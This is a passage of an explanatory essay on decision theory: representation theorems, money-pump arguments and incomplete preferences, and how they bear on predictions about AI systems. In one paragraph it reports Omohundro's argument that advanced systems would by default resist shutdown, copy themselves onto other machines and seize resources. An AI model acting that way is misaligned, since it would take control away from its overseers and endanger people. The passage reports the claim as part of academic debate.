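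The agent must also have a full list of states before it sees any evidence. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a poster for a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". You don't know whether these are enzymes, grammatical structures or mathematical objects. If you say the probability that all cydophines are abordites is 50%, you also have to decide whether it is 50% for semi-cydophines, and how likely cydophines are to be red. You could assign all these probabilities without contradicting yourself, but you would have no basis for them. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that it can be more rational to violate completeness or the sure-thing principle than to invent probabilities and act on them, for example when a health official must decide on a vaccine without knowing how many deaths it would cause or prevent. A defender of Savage can reply that the official has to choose anyway, and that her choice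 will favour some probabilities over others. That is a fair reply for a single decision, but the theorem requires one probability function that fits all her decisions, including those she will never face.

Values that depend on the state cause a different problem, because they make it impossible to read probabilities off choices. Seidenfeld (2007), in *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, a tutorial on imprecise probabilities, gives a short proof. Suppose one observer thinks the mountaineer assigns a storm a probability of 1/4 and values each consequence equally in any weather. Another thinks she assigns it 1/2, but that everything is worth half as much to her in a storm and one and a half times as much otherwise. Since

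1/4 × *u* = 1/2 × ½*u* and 3/4 × *u* = 1/2 × 1½*u*,

both observers calculate the same value for every act. They predict the same choices and disagree about what she believes. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we have assumed that her values don't change with the weather.

Then there is the question of how the agent learns. The standard method is conditioning, in which she discards the states that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. Suppose she thinks a storm 30% likely, and expects her barometer to fall in 80% of the cases with a storm and 20% of those without. If it falls, her new probability for a storm is

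0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63.

The postulates fix her current preferences about what to do if the barometer falls. They don't guarantee that she will still have those preferences when it does, because they apply only to a single moment. She will learn by conditioning only if she also sticks to her earlier plan.

Even if she does, conditioning only redistributes probability among states already on her list. It can't add an avalanche that she never thought of, and it can't raise a probability of zero. As Gilboa and colleagues note, someone who starts by giving zero probability to smoking being dangerous will never change his mind, whatever the evidence, and he breaks none of Savage's postulates. Conditioning also can't describe the discovery that a long sum equals 4,096, because the sum has the same answer in every state. We need a different model to describe reasoners whose beliefs break the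 laws of probability and then improve.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage recognized that his theory demands a lot of an agent. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), the revised edition of his 1954 book, contrasts two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of your life, in full detail and for every state of the world, and choosing one now. Savage called this utterly ridiculous, because the task is far beyond human powers. Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan this way.

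His solution was to work in small worlds. A grand world distinguishes every state that could matter to the person, and a small world ignores most of those distinctions. "Storm" and "no storm" make up a small world. A consequence in it, such as "the summit", leaves open whether the mountaineer's knee will survive the descent and whether she will miss her train. In the grand world, reaching the summit is therefore an act with uncertain results, and the utility of 1 that we gave it is already an average over those results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

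Researchers disagree about how far Savage's theory applies beyond small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if an agent can always consider the possible consequences before acting, and large if some possibilities can't be dealt with until they arise. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that Savage's modern followers treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, although Savage restricted it to small worlds. Gilboa and colleagues instead distinguish states that come naturally with the problem, such as the colour of a ball, from states that a theorist has to construct.

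Savage doubted that anyone could give exact rules for choosing a small world, and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. Before the mountaineer can satisfy the postulates, she has to decide that the weather matters and the colour of her rope doesn't, and the theorem doesn't describe how she decides. If she leaves out avalanches, she can be coherent about storms and still have to draw up a new list of states when the snow cracks. She can become coherent in a small world after thinking about a problem, and may lose that coherence when the problem changes, whereas in the grand world she would have to be coherent before she had learned anything.

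### The Dutch book, complete class and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems

Writers who cite Savage often cite three other results as well, which have different assumptions.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts and that together lose her money whatever happens, like the apple trade with the person who thought heads 60% likely and tails 70%. The Dutch book theorem states that such a set exists if and only if her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. It assumes that she will take either side of any bet at a price equal to her degree of belief times the prize, and that each extra unit of money is worth the same to her. The theorem constrains only beliefs, so someone whose probabilities obey those laws may still prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff, Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam.

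It also requires an agent to have fewer opinions than Savage's theorem does. Seidenfeld, explaining the version by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, takes an agent who has prices for only four events on the roll of a die: a one, "three or six", "one, two or three" and "one, two or four". If she prices them as for a fair die, her probabilities for a four and a six can each be anything from 0 to 1/3, as long as they sum to 1/3. Her four prices fix the probabilities of 22 of the 64 possible events. She can leave the others open and fill them in when she needs them, so an agent of this kind can start with few beliefs and add more without breaking the laws of probability. The theorem also doesn't require her to learn by conditioning. Showing that she should do so takes a separate argument.

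The assumption about prices is open to attack. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* discusses an objection by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Cináed thinks rain 60% likely and no rain 20% likely. By the pricing rule he should accept £65 for a promise to pay £100 if it rains. But if he weighs the outcomes by his own degrees of belief, the deal is worth

0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8,

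so he refuses. An incoherent person who calculates in this way may escape every Dutch book. He can still make a different mistake, though. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to the first of three possible states and none to "the second or third", yet an 80% chance to "the first or second" and none to the third. Option A pays 78 in the first state and 77 in the others. Option B pays 75 in the third state and 74 in the others. A is better in every state, but he values it at 0.7 × 78 = 54.6 and B at 0.8 × 74 = 59.2.

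The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, concerns policies for acting on evidence. Suppose the mountaineer's barometer is right 80% of the time in any weather, and she scores 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. If she follows the barometer, she averages 0.8 whether or not there is a storm. If she does the opposite, she averages 0.2, so that policy is dominated. Always climbing scores 1 without a storm and 0 with one, and always staying does the reverse. Neither of these is dominated, and nor is following the barometer. Always climbing is best if the probability of a storm is below 0.2, always staying is best if it is above 0.8, and following the barometer is best in between. According to the theorem, if there are finitely many states and she can randomise between policies, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities.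 But the theorem assumes a utility for each act in each state, and therefore a complete and transitive ranking of the results. So it constrains her to act on evidence as if she had coherent beliefs, but gives her no reason to have coherent preferences among the results.

Like Savage's theorem, the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, by the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, derives both beliefs and utilities from preferences that meet certain constraints. It drops the division into acts, states and consequences. The mountaineer ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be, so "there is a storm" and "I stay in the hut" go into the same list. If two propositions can't both be true, the news that one or the other is true must rank somewhere between them. She no longer has to rank being in the hut, glad to have missed the storm, when there is no storm, and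 her values may depend on the weather. She must still rank all the propositions completely and transitively, and there must be no limit to how finely she can divide them. However, her preferences usually don't determine her probabilities. Two observers who know her entire ranking may attribute different probabilities of a storm to her, and asking more about her preferences wouldn't settle which of them is right.

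## An agent with circular preferences and the money-pump arguments

The two theorems distinguish coherent preferences from incoherent ones but give no reason to be coherent. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide that reason. The simplest ones apply to cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity.

A person can have circular preferences without being confused. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes sweet coffee, so she prefers three lumps to one.

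### Three slices and a penny

Yudkowsky's example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is about pizza. A woman prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a slice of mushroom when someone starts offering her trades:

| She gives up | She gets | Why she agrees |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom and one penny | pineapple | she prefers pineapple to mushroom |
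| pineapple | onion | she prefers onion to pineapple |
| onion | mushroom | she prefers mushroom to onion |

She ends up with the mushroom slice she started with and one penny less, and the trader can then start again. Her strategy is dominated, because if she had refused every trade she would have the same slice and the penny. The example doesn't show which of her three preferences is at fault. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings from best to worst would have saved her the penny.

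She might try to avoid the money pump by refusing to give up anything for pineapple, even though she prefers it to mushroom. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up at least a little to get it. She could give up money, time, effort or anything else she would rather keep.

### Looking ahead

The woman treats each trade as if it were the last. Gustafsson thinks her loss therefore proves little, since anyone can lose to a trader who knows what is coming when they don't. He requires the agent to know the whole sequence of offers in advance. The agent can then use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last choice, taking that as given when she considers the choice before it, and continuing back to the start.

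Suppose that refusing any of the three trades ends the trading. If she held the onion slice, she would swap it for mushroom. So when she holds pineapple and the trader offers onion, accepting would leave her with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she would refuse. The first trade therefore amounts to buying a pineapple slice for a penny, which she is glad to do. The pump fails because she stops there, with a slice she prefers to the one she had.

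The trader can rearrange the offers to exploit her foresight. In this version, which Gustafsson developed with Rabinowicz and calls the Upfront Money Pump, she starts with the mushroom slice, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a penny to end the trading now | mushroom, one penny poorer | the trader offers onion |
| Swap mushroom for onion | onion | the trader offers pineapple |
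| Swap mushroom for pineapple | pineapple | mushroom |

She would accept the pineapple offer because she prefers pineapple to mushroom. Refusing onion would therefore get her pineapple, and she prefers onion, so she would accept the onion. So refusing to pay the penny would get her onion. She prefers mushroom to onion, even with a penny less, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the same slice without paying.

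An earlier repair, in which the trader repeats any offer that is turned down, also works against an agent who uses backward induction. But its reasoning includes choices that she could reach only by first making a mistake, and after a mistake she might reasonably stop trusting herself to choose well. In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so the argument needs to assume only that she trusts herself at choices she could reach without a mistake. If small changes in money don't disturb her preferences, Gustafsson can use a longer series of offers to make her pay over a million dollars to keep what she already has.

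One could defend the woman by arguing that paying the penny is sensible, because she knows she won't refuse both the onion and the pineapple and so can't end up with a mushroom slice for free. Gustafsson agrees that her payment is rational given her preferences. He blames the preferences themselves, since only the cycle prevents her from relying on herself to refuse.

### A pump for people who make the Allais choices

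Similar reasoning applies to independence. In the Allais problem, many people prefer 2B, a 10% chance of five million dollars, to 2A, an 11% chance of one million. Someone with this preference violates independence if she would also rather have a million for certain than a 10-in-11 chance of five million, because 2A is an 11% chance of getting the first of these options and 2B is an 11% chance of getting the second, with nothing otherwise.

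Gustafsson gives a general tree for violations of this kind. In this agent's case, she starts with 2B, and the draw takes place in two stages. She first learns whether the winning ticket is among numbers 1 to 11. If it is, her gamble becomes a 10-in-11 chance of five million.

```
Offer 1: pay $1 to rule out any later offer
├── accept → 2B, less $1
└── refuse
    ├── tickets 12–100 (89%) → nothing
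    └── tickets 1–11 (11%)
        Offer 2: swap the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million
                 for a certain $1 million
        ├── accept → $1 million
        └── refuse → 10-in-11 chance of $5 million
```

If the second offer came, she would take the certain million. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her an 11% chance of a million, which is 2A. Accepting it gives her 2B less a dollar. She prefers 2B to 2A by more than a dollar, so she pays. But refusing both offers would have given her 2B for free, so whichever ticket comes up, she is a dollar poorer than if she had refused both.

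Someone who instead prefers the 10-in-11 chance to the certain million violates independence when she chooses 1A over 1B, and a trader can exploit her with a decision tree of the same shape. Gustafsson gives a more complicated money pump for people who make the Allais choices but have no preference between the two. So the person who worked through the algebra and kept her original choices can lose money by them if a trader makes her these offers.

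The tree works only on an agent whose preference reverses when both options are diluted. An agent who prefers X to Y but becomes indifferent after the dilution also violates the independence axiom that the utility theorem requires. To show that this is irrational, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity, and his argument for transitivity also relies on completeness. His whole case therefore depends on a separate money pump against agents with preferential gaps, which critics dispute more than any of his others.

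### Continuity: a payment for almost nothing

Gustafsson concedes that he has no true money pump for continuity. Suppose you prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. You hold a lottery ticket that almost certainly gives you two bars but otherwise kills you. You would pay a penny to exchange it for two bars for certain. You would pay the same penny whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion, so a trader could collect it for almost nothing in return.

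However, you do get something, since the exchange removes a real risk of death. Gustafsson calls the principle that forbids such payments compelling but grants that it may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what you could keep for free. He also notes that no trader can inflict a sure loss on an agent like the one who uses money only to break ties between equal chances of dying. So even if all of Gustafsson's other arguments succeed, an agent can be immune to money pumps without having a utility function of the kind the theorem describes.

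### Sticking to the plan

A common reply to money pumps is that the woman should make a plan and keep to it. If she decides at the start to refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump, and then does so, she keeps her slice and her penny. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Edward McClennen.

Gustafsson asks what happens when the trader offers her pineapple. She still prefers pineapple to mushroom, and if her preferences cover everything she cares about, including any value she places on keeping plans, then refusing means choosing what she likes less. A defender can say that the plan leaves her better off than if she had never made it, but by then her only choice is between a mushroom slice and a pineapple slice.

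Making the plan might change her preferences so that she now likes mushroom best. She then escapes by giving up her cycle, which Gustafsson counts as a success for his argument. Or the plan might bind her, so that she can't abandon it later. But binding herself is an option the trader didn't offer, and the trader could make it too expensive to be worth taking.

In the most promising version of resolute choice, she cares about the plan itself, or about not being a money pump. "Pineapple, having broken my plan" is then a different outcome from "pineapple", and she may like it less than mushroom. Gustafsson replies that caring about this is irrational, because whatever reason she had for the plan no longer applies when she reaches the last offer, and regret about a lost opportunity is regret about a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally want, which purely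 formal decision theory doesn't do. Anyone who thinks a person may rationally value keeping her word to herself can reject the restriction, and the pump then fails against an agent who has that value.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes a related policy called self-regulation. Where she can, the agent avoids any option that might lead to a result she would have rejected if she had chosen from all the possible results at the start. Since she would never choose "mushroom, one penny poorer" when plain mushroom was available, she turns down the first offer. Ahmed argues that even if backward induction shows her to be irrational, she still keeps her money. Gustafsson answers that keeping her money is beside the point, because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are irrational. He also adds a more elaborate pump designed to work on self-regulating agents. But whether a machine loses money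 matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what it will do. An engineer could build a system that sticks to its plans, and it would avoid the Upfront Money Pump whether or not its reasons were rational.

### From losses to predictions about machines

Writers on AI have used these losses to predict how systems will change. Omohundro applied his claim of convergence to systems of every kind. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he gave neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers as example starting points, and argued that self-improvement will tend to remove a system's vulnerabilities to loss or death. On this account, a machine can start with incoherent preferences but will tend to lose them if it can improve itself.

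Omohundro (2008) built on this picture to argue that advanced systems could be dangerous by default. Unless its designers took special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. No one would have to program these behaviors, because they would follow from the robot's pursuit of goals.

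*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses an example from Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky extends this to trade-offs between goods. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she received but accepted only two or three for each orange she gave up, so no fixed exchange rate fits all her trades. Yudkowsky presents this as one of a large family of results showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must look coherent in some corresponding way.

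The argument that capable systems will look like expected-utility maximisers therefore has two premises. The first is that agents whose preferences don't fit any utility function are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and the second is that sufficiently capable systems won't pursue such strategies.

### The dispute over the word "theorem"

In 2023, EJT objected that writers present the first of these premises as a theorem, although none of the theorems they cite states it. The representation theorems don't mention trades or losses. The Dutch book and complete class theorems deal with losses or dominated policies, but they don't establish that an agent's preferences are coherent. Gustafsson's money pumps connect the axioms to losses, but they are philosophical arguments with disputable premises, such as the claim that a rational agent will not stick to a plan against her preferences.

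A commenter replied that EJT had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose that for any two situations there is a definite amount the agent would pay to move from one to the other, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose also that no round trip costs the agent money overall. Then if it would pay to go from mushroom to pineapple, and from pineapple to onion, it must demand payment to go from onion back to mushroom, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

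EJT accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that a utility function exists. The theorem also assumes completeness, by giving the agent a price for every move. The commenter agreed that completeness is a real assumption, but thought it unfair to fault a plain-English summary for leaving out some of a theorem's conditions. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake, which is partly a question of wording. But a reader who believed that a theorem derives utility functions just from avoiding dominated strategies would have been wrong, and too confident in the prediction about machines.

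A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, tries to state a theorem that would settle the matter. It models a one-player game in which the player receives information about a hidden fact as she acts. She may not be able to rank every outcome. The post tests whether one strategy dominates another by comparing them under every possible value of the hidden fact. It conjectures that a strategy is dominated unless it maximises expected utility for some probabilities and utilities.

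The post then disproves the conjecture. Suppose that the hidden fact is a whole number. You can decline to play, in which case nothing happens, or you can name a number. If you name the hidden number you lose, and otherwise you win. Declining is not dominated, because any number you name might be the hidden one. But declining doesn't maximise expected utility either. Say that losing is *a* units worse than declining, winning is *b* units better, and you think that the number *n* has probability *p* of being the hidden one. Compared with declining, naming *n* is worth

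(1 − *p*)*b* − *pa* = *b* − *p*(*a* + *b*),

which is positive whenever *p* is less than *b*/(*a* + *b*). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some number must be this improbable. Even if losing means death and winning means a cookie, an expected-utility maximiser will play, as long as both utilities are finite.

Someone who declines because she will accept no chance of death is like the person who would not risk her life for a second candy bar. One reader of the post objected that she is passing up free money, since the odds are as good as she likes. The post's author replied that the conjecture was supposed to show that she must think in terms of odds, so one can't assume this when criticising her. According to the post, the conjecture holds by the complete class theorem for games in which only the first action matters. The post leaves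 open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

### Would a capable system avoid exploitation?

Bales examines the argument about AI without assuming it is a theorem. He breaks it into three claims: an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to exploitation, artificial general intelligence won't be open to exploitation, and it would be useful to know that such a system behaves as if maximising expected utility. He rejects the first claim because of continuity, for the reasons Gustafsson concedes. Unlike EJT, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model how a system behaves. He also considers giving up continuity, since some formal models of choice do without it, though they constrain an agent's behaviour less.

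The claim that advanced systems will avoid exploitation has some initial support. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, competition eliminates the worse ones, and AI itself may help to improve later systems. But Bales points out that successful institutions can have cyclic preferences. On a company board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences then form a cycle, even though each member can have a consistent ranking. Boards keep using majority voting under fierce commercial pressure, so either cycles rarely do them much harm or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Bales doesn't treat this as decisive, and a board's circumstances may differ a good deal from a machine's. Still, the example shows that a procedure that allows cycles can survive competition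 for a long time.

Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth much. Fraudsters profit from false information and investors from better information, and both methods work on people with perfectly coherent preferences. Removing preference cycles also takes effort that could go towards, for example, understanding the stock market. It takes computation too, though a system can limit this by approximating or by using a coarser description of the world.

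Circular preferences also cause a problem for a system that designs its own successor, the case that interested Omohundro. Suppose the system has the pizza preferences and builds a successor that ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last. The successor will pay to swap a mushroom slice for an onion slice. But its designer prefers mushroom to onion, so from the designer's point of view the successor is paying for a worse slice. A similar problem arises whichever preference the designer reverses to break the cycle.

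Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. This still allows a weaker prediction, that development will push systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations that arise often and carry a serious risk of exploitation. It leaves open how close they will come.

### How a cycle can go unpunished

An agent that starts out with circular preferences loses by them only under certain conditions. The pizza eater must be offered the right slices in the right order, and she must pay for at least one of the swaps. If the shop sells only onion and pineapple, she will choose onion every time and look consistent. If all the swaps are free, she can keep going around the cycle and lose only time.

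A trader who wants the woman's money also has to know how far ahead she looks. The simple pump works only if she considers one trade at a time, and the Upfront Money Pump works only if she has foresight. If she is short-sighted, she refuses to pay a penny for the mushroom slice she already holds. She also refuses to swap it for onion, which she likes less, then accepts pineapple, which she likes more, and has paid nothing. If she later learns to plan ahead, the Upfront Money Pump will work on her and the simple one no longer will.

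The pump also requires her to act on her preferences reliably. If she follows each of them half the time, independently of the others, she will complete the simple pump's three trades in one attempt out of eight on average. If she distrusts strangers and refuses every swap, she loses nothing. Gustafsson mentions evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely. This doesn't show that they have repaired their preferences, because they could also stop losing money by walking away from the trader. Whether the loss gives her a reason to change her preferences is a separate question.

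The trader doesn't have to be a swindler or even know about the cycle. Alice lost her apples in three trades that could have happened at three ordinary market stalls. Such losses add up faster when each round costs more. At one penny a round and one round a week, the pizza eater loses 52 cents a year and may never notice, whereas Omohundro's traveller pays a taxi fare every time she changes city.

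## An agent that leaves some options unranked

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence rely on completeness, the axiom that an agent with a preferential gap violates. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, both as a description of people and as a norm for them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but doesn't assume completeness.

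### Gaps and ties

Thornley, the philosopher who posts as EJT, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a woman prefers neither, even when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Adding the dollar is the same test as discounting the trip to Cardiff, and it shows that she has a gap.

Gustafsson uses a similar test, with a small loss instead of a small gain. He points out that without a difference like this between gaps and ties, the completeness axiom would have no practical content. If we took an agent with complete preferences and relabeled all its ties as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit.

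*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions that people leave options unranked because the options' properties are unclear, because they lack time, or because working out an answer takes effort. The woman might close these gaps if she thought for another hour. Others might remain however long she thought, because she cares about both money and memories and has no exchange rate between them.

### One agent with several utility functions

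No single utility function fits her preferences, but a set of them can. Suppose she has two, one that puts more weight on money and one that puts more weight on memories:

| | Money function | Memory function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg (A) | 3 | 1 |
| Egg, less a fee (A−) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Album (B) | 1 | 3 |

She likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function *u* in her set agrees:

EU*ᵤ*(X) ≥ EU*ᵤ*(Y) for all *u*.

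Both functions rank the egg above the egg less a fee, so she prefers the egg without the fee. They rank the egg and the album in different orders, so she has a gap between those two. They also rank the album and the egg less a fee in different orders, so the fee doesn't close the gap.

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that such a set exists for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness. Their theorem covers every finite list of prizes and many infinite ones. Infinite cases need care, and in a 1964 correction Aumann withdrew one of his original theorems as false. That theorem does hold if finitely many functions define the preferences, as they do here, or if the preferences satisfy a stronger version of continuity.

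Lotteries make gaps more awkward. Suppose there is also a watch that scores 1.5 on both functions. The woman doesn't rank it against the egg or the album. But a coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected utility of 2 on both functions, so she must prefer the toss to the watch, even though she prefers neither prize to the watch. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes the axiom that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The woman's preference for the toss violates this axiom. The paper proves that with gaps over a rich enough range of options, the axiom conflicts with independence. An agent with gaps may therefore have to give up one of the two principles, which are compatible when preferences are complete.

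In a related puzzle, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and then someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, the woman has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives her the same chance of each prize as the right box, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she is rationally required to prefer the left box. The left box also has the higher average utility on both of her utility functions, because of the extra dollar.

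### A pump that tempts but doesn't force

The usual money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, needs only two trades. The woman starts with the egg and knows both offers in advance:

```
Offer 1: swap the egg for the album
├── refuse → egg
└── accept
    Offer 2: swap the album for the egg, less a fee
    ├── refuse → album
    └── accept → egg, less a fee
```

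She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a fee, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she has paid a fee for an egg she could have kept for free.

But nothing in her preferences makes her accept either offer. With circular preferences, the agent preferred to take each step of the pump. Here she may instead keep the album at the second offer, and then the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg, which he may not have wanted. Gustafsson agrees that this makes it a poor scheme for a trader. The scheme can still worry the woman, because she has no preference that reliably stops her from accepting both offers.

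Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up the egg for the album, she won't take the egg minus a fee. Keeping the album doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred the egg minus a fee to the album.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes her choose something she likes less than an available alternative, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and she can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose she can either keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. If she liked both B and C less than A, she would foresee this and keep A. Now suppose she moves on, and the policy forbids B, because she prefers A to B, and leaves her with C, although she prefers B to C. By transitivity she also prefers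 A to C, so she would have kept A and never faced the choice between B and C.

The argument extends to longer sequences. If she likes an option less than a forbidden one, she also likes it less than the option she turned down, so the policy forbids it too. The policy therefore never makes her pass over a forbidden option for one she likes less.

The policy can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity. She might turn down A for the sake of C. The policy would then forbid B and leave her with C, which she likes less than B. She also needs foresight. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, and the trader unexpectedly takes the album back and offers her only the egg less one fee or the egg less two. The policy forbids both. Thornley would blame her loss on her ignorance of the trader's plans rather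 than on a defect in her preferences. Finally, she needs a memory, because a machine that keeps no record of what it has turned down can't follow the policy.

### A pump that forces

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He regards the fact that she once turned down the egg as a sunk cost. The egg is gone by the time of the second offer, and he thinks only the options still available should matter to her. If she ends up paying the fee, he thinks her mistake was making the first swap. A cautious agent refuses that swap because it could lead to something worse than the egg and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the egg.

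Caution defeats the two-step pump, but Gustafsson has designed another, the Precaution Money Pump, that turns caution against her. She again starts with the egg, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay one fee to end the trading | egg, less one fee | the trader makes offer 2 |
| 2. Pay two fees to end the trading | egg, less two fees | the trader makes offer 3 |
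| 3. Swap the egg for the album | album | the trader makes offer 4 |
| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one fee | album, less one fee | egg |

Each fee takes 0.5 off both scores, so every version of the egg in the table is still unranked against both versions of the album. She might therefore accept or refuse offer 4. This means that refusing offer 3 could leave her with the album less a fee, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg less two fees and the album, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her two fees, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less one fee. So she pays the first fee, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

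Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. At offer 4, an agent who follows it has already turned down the album, so she won't take the album less a fee. At offer 2, she has already refused to pay one fee, so she won't pay two. Refusing offer 1 will therefore get her either the egg or the album. She prefers the egg to the egg less a fee, and she doesn't prefer the egg less a fee to the album, so caution now requires her to refuse.

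The main question is whether an option that is no longer available may influence a choice among those that remain. Gustafsson made the same objection to resolute choice, but it was stronger there because the pizza eater, to stick to her plan, had to keep a mushroom slice when she could have had pineapple, which she liked more. The woman with the egg only has to settle choices that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain to settle such choices by a fixed rule, and he acknowledges that his argument would fail if it were irrational for her to depart from the rule.

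Even if Gustafsson is right that a rational agent may ignore the past, it doesn't follow that a machine will. His principle would permit the agent to take the egg less a fee at the second offer. But an engineer could still program a machine to use Thornley's policy when choosing between options it doesn't rank, and the machine would keep its money.

### The case for signing a contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps are costly even when no one is trying to exploit them. They imagine that they have to share a pizza, and give each topping a utility:

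| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

A few times, someone offers to swap John and David's pizza for one of a random kind, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by first accepting anchovy.

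So before the trading starts, they sign a contract. John will accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and David will accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. Together they now have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This could be a bad deal for David, because if the second kind of trade comes up much more often than the first, the pair will have anchovy, one of his favourites, less often than before. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by drawing lots at the signing to decide whether each concession takes effect, with the odds set so that the pair gets anchovy exactly as often as without the contract. On average, the contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, and both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

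The same reasoning is meant to apply to a single agent with several utility functions. It requires three options where the agent prefers one to another but ranks neither against the third, such as the egg, the egg less a fee and the album. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that the incentive disappears only when a single utility function fits them.

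Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch, and it has some odd features. The two men who sign the contract must expect the same offers, or they may not agree on the odds. They also look ahead when they sign it but not while they trade. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination is realistic in some cases, because a designer, evolution or a training process might shape an agent's preferences to suit future trades, even if the agent itself never looks ahead. The pressure toward coherence would then come from outside the agent.

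In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way of choosing, in which the agent refuses any trade that one of its utility functions counts as a loss. An agent willing to trade between unranked options could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without a contract. If it followed Thornley's policy, it couldn't go back from pepperoni to mushroom by the same route. On this view, the agent misses out on pepperoni because it refuses such trades, and it could accept them and still leave some options unranked.

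### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen gives a formal version of this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He refines a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. At each point it sets aside any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it. If several remain, it chooses one that wasn't worse than an alternative at an earlier point. In the two-step pump, after the first swap, the woman can keep the album or swap again for the egg less a fee. The rule excludes the second swap because, at the start, swapping twice was worse than keeping the egg.

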